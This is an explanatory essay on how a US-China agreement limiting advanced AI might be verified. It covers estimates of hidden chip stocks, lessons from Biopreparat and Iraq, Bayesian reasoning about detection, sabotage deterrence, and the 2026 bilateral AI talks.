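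Human sources exposed Biopreparat, and *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make such sources more valuable by making technical collection cheap and flooding analysts with disinformation and noise. But the same disinformation could help a fabricator like Curveball, whose story analysts judged by its technical detail.

Research on algorithms leaves almost no trace. The MIRI researcher cites early work that found about two-thirds of recent AI innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. Such a cluster would draw around 22 kilowatts, which any office building could hide. But some of these ideas might fail at a larger scale, so a project would still need big experiments to find out which ones work. That is the main reason to think that monitors who control chips can also slow secret research.

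Forbidden work inside a permitted data center is also hard to detect from outside. Monitors could switch the chips off and confirm they draw no power, but this leaves the chips unused. Engineers might build hardware that recognizes what kind of work a chip is doing, but that will probably take years. MIRI's proposal would require developers to report any training run above 10²² arithmetic operations, along with its code, so that inspectors could look for unapproved methods. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would reach that threshold in about a week. The rule would therefore cover fairly small experiments, but only on chips monitors already know about.

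### How many chips would escape

The MIRI researcher expects inspectors to find the vast majority of existing chips and practically all new ones, but guesses that computing power equal to 10,000 to 500,000 H100 chips would go undetected. States might hide chips before the agreement starts, or buy gaming chips in bulk and modify them. The hidden amount should shrink as chips wear out, though MIRI knows of no good estimate of how fast.

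The researcher says nobody knows the figure, and the range is too wide to support many conclusions. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took 2.8 million hours of chip time, so 10,000 similar chips could repeat it in about twelve days. Even the low guess would let a state secretly train a model like the one that surprised the world in 2025. Whether the state could train a dangerous model depends on how much computing power that would take, which is equally uncertain.

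The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, built a more explicit model for its 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In the scenario, the United States and China move nearly all AI chips into data centers that each can audit, and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both countries carry out their plans competently. It estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that China could get between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating.

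In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so 0.1 percent is 200,000 and 1.4 percent is 2.8 million. The power figures below use the H100's consumption. Newer chips do the same work with less electricity, so the real loads would be lower.

| Estimate | Hidden H100-equivalents | Power at H100 efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI researcher, low guess | 10,000 | 14 megawatts |
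| MIRI researcher, high guess | 500,000 | 700 megawatts |
| AI Futures Project, low end | 200,000 | 280 megawatts |
| AI Futures Project, median | 1.5 million | 2,100 megawatts |
| AI Futures Project, high end | 2.8 million | 3,900 megawatts |

The two sets of figures describe different years, since MIRI's researcher was writing about a time with far fewer chips. Signing an agreement later would leave a larger hidden stock of chips even if the monitors caught the same share.

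The median of 1.5 million leaves out the chance that the United States finds the project after it has acquired the chips and started running. In a comment under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one of the modelers writes that such a project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. He gives it about a 10 percent chance of reaching top human expert ability undetected before 2040. The group also imagined a Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam, and thinks it would probably fail.

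Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, gives the public version in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). In it, monitors trace 98.5 percent of chips, and a rival that hid the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The 1.5 percent figure is about the top of the modelers' range, so he is deliberately assuming a bad case.

The assumption of competence is harder to accept. Alexander admits that in Plan A America makes only good choices, so the model cannot include the errors that the Iraq inquiries found. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that by the project's own assessment, work on physical inspection, reliable reporting and large-scale monitoring has not started or is off track, yet the scenario needs all of it within about three years. The words "unambiguous evidence" also matter,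 because China might divert 1 percent of the world's chips while leaving plenty of ambiguous evidence, and the model does not settle what a president would do with that. George W. Bush declined to act even though he had photographs from inside the Syrian reactor.

Both groups rely on layers of checks, including supplier records, satellite images, power data, inspections and whistleblowers, because a cheater has to evade all of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that chip records would expose 60 percent of hidden projects, satellites and power data 50 percent, and human sources 40 percent. If the layers were independent, only 12 percent of projects would escape all three. But a state that bought its chips before record-keeping began and spread them over ordinary buildings would evade the first two, and the chance of finding it would fall from 88 to 40 percent. The higher estimate depends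 on the layers being independent, and Biopreparat's cover story defeated both imagery and intercepts.

### Silos, fermenters and missing records

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists whose work Daley uses, argue that a weapon is easier to limit when observers can easily tell it from a civilian product and when its technology is less embedded in ordinary industry. Missile silos are easy to limit on both counts, while fermenters are hard on both, partly because the plants around them may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

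AI has features of both, and other features that resemble neither.

| Feature of AI | Closest remembered case | Where AI differs |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centers need land and power | Missile silos, which satellites could count | A silo has one purpose, and a data center can change its work within a day |
| The same chips do permitted and forbidden work | Soviet fermenters | A data center can keep logs of what its chips did |
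| Small clusters fit in ordinary buildings | Iraqi enrichment work before 1991, some of it beside inspected plants | Few factories make the chips, so monitors can start from a total |
| Some chips will be missing from the records | Iraq's unaccounted-for anthrax | Monitors can count chips one by one, but cannot count spores |
| A few hundred people may be essential | Biopreparat, which defectors exposed | AI systems may take over much of the researchers' work |

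The differences in the first two rows partly offset each other. A photograph of a data center reveals less than one of a missile silo because it does not show what the chips are doing. But records from inside the data center could reveal more than an inspector would learn from an empty fermenter, if the monitors trust the equipment that produced the records.

Given what happened with Iraq, the fourth row should worry AI negotiators most. In a world with 200 million H100-equivalents, a 1 percent error in the records would leave 2 million unexplained, more than the median hidden project in the AI Futures model. Records can be wrong without any cheating because chips break, companies go bankrupt, and owners resell equipment without telling anyone. An honest state would probably show a gap about as large as a dishonest one, so the gap by itself would be weak evidence of cheating. Before 2003,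 analysts took gaps of this kind for hidden Iraqi weapons.

Monitors could reduce this danger by agreeing beforehand how large a discrepancy to expect, perhaps from a trial on chips whose fate everyone knows. They could then compare the actual discrepancy with a baseline, which analysts counting trucks at Iraqi depots in 2002 did not have.

The habit of explaining away an empty search has already appeared in writing about Chinese AI. Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, suggests that a large Chinese command complex may conceal a data center for building AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. He says a preliminary, non-specialist review found no public evidence of large-scale computing there, but adds that a government committed to a covert program would try to hide it. As with the searches in Iraq, possible concealment is a reason to give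 the empty search less weight, but it is not evidence that the data center exists. A large data center would need power lines and cooling equipment, so finding no sign of them should lower the probability at least a little.

### How long a secret has to last

Biopreparat had existed for some fifteen years when Vladimir Pasechnik defected, so Western services had a long time to get a source inside it. If a service has a 20 percent chance each year of recruiting someone inside a secret program, its chance of having at least one source is about 5 percent after three months, 20 percent after one year, and 96 percent after fifteen years. The same service would therefore nearly always uncover a slow program but rarely a fast one.

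Historical records of detection mostly concern programs that took years, so they provide little evidence about AI unless a covert AI project would also take years. Analysts disagree sharply about whether it would. Alexander's figure of more than a decade is for a project confined to a small hidden stock of chips. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson warns that a secret project could reach superintelligence within a week. Under Plan A, a huge stock of permitted chips and published but banned algorithms would accumulate, and a cheater would only have to start using this "dry tinder".

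Both could be right, because they describe different kinds of cheating. Using a hidden stock of chips is slow, which gives spies time to find it. Misusing a declared data center could be very fast, but it would happen where monitors already have equipment and people. An intelligence service that learned from Iraq and Biopreparat to look for secret buildings might prepare for the wrong kind of cheating. Daley also points out that if monitors detect a forbidden training run only after someone has finished it and copied the model, they are too late to give a warning.

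Detecting a hidden AI project may also become harder each year, unlike detecting silos. Alexander expects that as chips and algorithms improve, an AI that needs a city-sized data center today may later need only a university laboratory's equipment. He thinks that would make an agreement between distrustful states impossible, since anyone could hide a few computers. In the debate over the AI Futures scenario, one commenter asked what would keep a deal stable if both governments learned of an extremely efficient algorithm, since each could then run superintelligent systems without the other noticing. A second commenter, who favored strict limits on publishing research, replied that secrecy would mainly provide more time, but nobody in the exchange offered a way to detect cheating.

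### How the choice of precedent changes the confidence

The MIRI researcher suggests that the United States and China could place auditors inside AI companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each American nuclear power plant. This comparison supports the post's optimistic view that a lack of political will is the main obstacle to verification. But the American inspectors work for the same government that licenses the plants. Foreign auditors in an unwilling state would be more like the IAEA's inspectors in Iraq before 1991, who missed work in buildings next to the ones they inspected.

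Alexander uses arms treaties as precedents. The START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted for decades before Russia's war in Ukraine undermined them, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years by his count. He concludes that deals end for political reasons, so the parties should get what they want from one within a decade or two. The AI Futures modelers similarly give the deal about a 50 percent chance of dissolving or becoming seriously degraded by 2040, five times the chance they give a covert project of succeeding. The two risks are connected, however, because a deal can dissolve if one side becomes convinced, rightly or wrongly, that the other is cheating.

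Daley, the least confident of the three, starts from the failed test ban of 1963 and the contrast between silos and fermenters. He expects monitors will never prove that no one is cheating, and would settle for catching serious violations early enough to respond.

Under Bayes' rule, the historical case a government uses for comparison can greatly change what it should conclude when its intelligence service finds nothing. Suppose two governments both give a 20 percent chance that a rival has a hidden project, and their services raise false alarms in 5 percent of innocent cases. One government thinks of missile silos and assumes its service would detect 95 percent of projects. After an all-clear, it should put the chance of a hidden project at about 1 percent. The other thinks of Biopreparat and assumes a detection rate of 30 percent. After an all-clear, it should still put the chance at about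 16 percent, and it might reasonably refuse to sign an agreement.

Neither choice is arbitrary, since a large data center is easier to find than a laboratory. A careful government would use several detection rates, one for each way of cheating, and estimate how likely the rival is to choose each. A rival will avoid large buildings if it knows satellites can find them, so the overall rate should be closer to the rate for the method that is hardest to detect.

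### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley argues that better sensors can make an agreement harder to reach. He imagines an American-Chinese agreement under which each side must declare any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. Neither has to stop training, and each gives up only the chance to surprise the other, so the agreement is weaker than a cap on AI. He thinks both would want it only if neither expects a short lead to become permanent, because a state close to decisive superiority would not want to announce its position.

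The basic difficulty, as political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe it, is that the access that reassures one side also exposes the other's weaknesses, which could be exploited in a war. In Daley's examples for AI, a series of harmless-looking reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine these with satellite pictures and data on hiring and power use to work out when the next model is due. Because the other side can store the data, a government also has to consider what a more capable AI might extract from them in ten years.

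Better analysis therefore increases what a state gives away with every report it hands over. That would speed up the cycle of secrecy and suspicion that Daley expects. His proposed remedy is "filterability", monitoring that reveals compliance and nothing else, in a form the inspected side can check. Researchers have reduced leakage in six small verification tasks, but he calls it conjecture that this would work for leading AI laboratories against a hostile state. Scientists spent two decades testing methods that later went into the nuclear test ban treaty, and he thinks developing methods for AI cannot take that long.

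SALT I, which relied on satellites and no inspectors, is the best counterexample. Daley's mechanism is strongest for monitoring that needs cooperation, because a state can refuse to hand over its logs but cannot keep satellites from passing overhead. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing power without a rival's help. Such tools could give a government some confidence before negotiations start. They would be better at finding large buildings than at revealing the work inside, so negotiators would still face the fermenter problem.

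### Deterrence by sabotage

Some writers would rely on the threat of sabotage instead of an agreement. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state racing for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or if necessary by bombing its data centers. They called the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Wang is the executive who claimed that DeepSeek was hiding H100s.

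The threat works only if governments trust their intelligence enough to attack a rival's data center after a warning and to hold back after an all-clear. Nuclear deterrence requires less trust in intelligence, because a state does not need to find a secret project to retaliate once a missile attack has begun.

The chance of a false alarm would grow with each review of the evidence. Suppose a government reviews its rival every three months, and an innocent rival looks guilty in 5 percent of reviews. If the reviews were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would be 87 percent. Cutting the rate to 1 percent would still leave a 33 percent chance. A government that remembered the false alarm over Iraq in 2002 might demand so much proof that its threat to attack would no longer deter rivals. If it focused on the Iraqi program it had missed in 1991, it might attack on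 thin evidence.

The threat also works better against known data centers than secret ones, which are safe from it until somebody finds them. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that recounts an attempted attack on a component of one American data center, which could have shut it down for months, and an attack on another in which intruders stole intellectual property. These are second-hand accounts from unnamed officials and operators. If they are accurate, China can threaten the American data centers it knows about, and may also see enough inside them to trust its own assessments when it finds nothing alarming. Better security would protect American models and leave China less sure of what the laboratories are doing.

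In Plan A's version of the threat, American data centers would stand in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could destroy them, and the chips would need regular encrypted messages from the rival government to keep working. Friedman objects that one side might destroy valuable, defenseless data centers in a false alarm, or strike early for fear of losing its own. Davidson, in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, worries that detection might take several days, which could be too slow. Withholding the messages seems better than destroying data centers, because a government could stop the chips on fairly weak evidence and restart them if it turned out to be wrong. A false alarm would then leave the chips idle for some days but destroy no buildings.

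MIRI's researcher expects leaders who fear superintelligence to go further and threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of any state that cannot prove to their satisfaction that it has stopped. The researcher calls this "verification at gunpoint." Iraq could not meet that burden of proof before the 2003 invasion, and a state that had shut down its AI research but lost track of 1 percent of its chips might not meet it either.

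### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

None of this monitoring is yet part of any American-Chinese agreement. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that President Trump and President Xi ended their Washington summit in September 2026 without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that a new dialogue would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly matching statements from the two governments, which promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The quoted passages do not mention inspections, chip counts or any other way for either side to check on the other.

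The November talks added some subjects. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. After Trump and Xi met in China that month, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Trump meanwhile said he opposed any global regulation that would control or stifle AI.

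The incident channel could still help with false alarms, since a government worried by a strange pattern of computing could ask about it before acting. But it would have only its rival's word for the answer, and that did not satisfy the United States in the case of the *Yinhe*.
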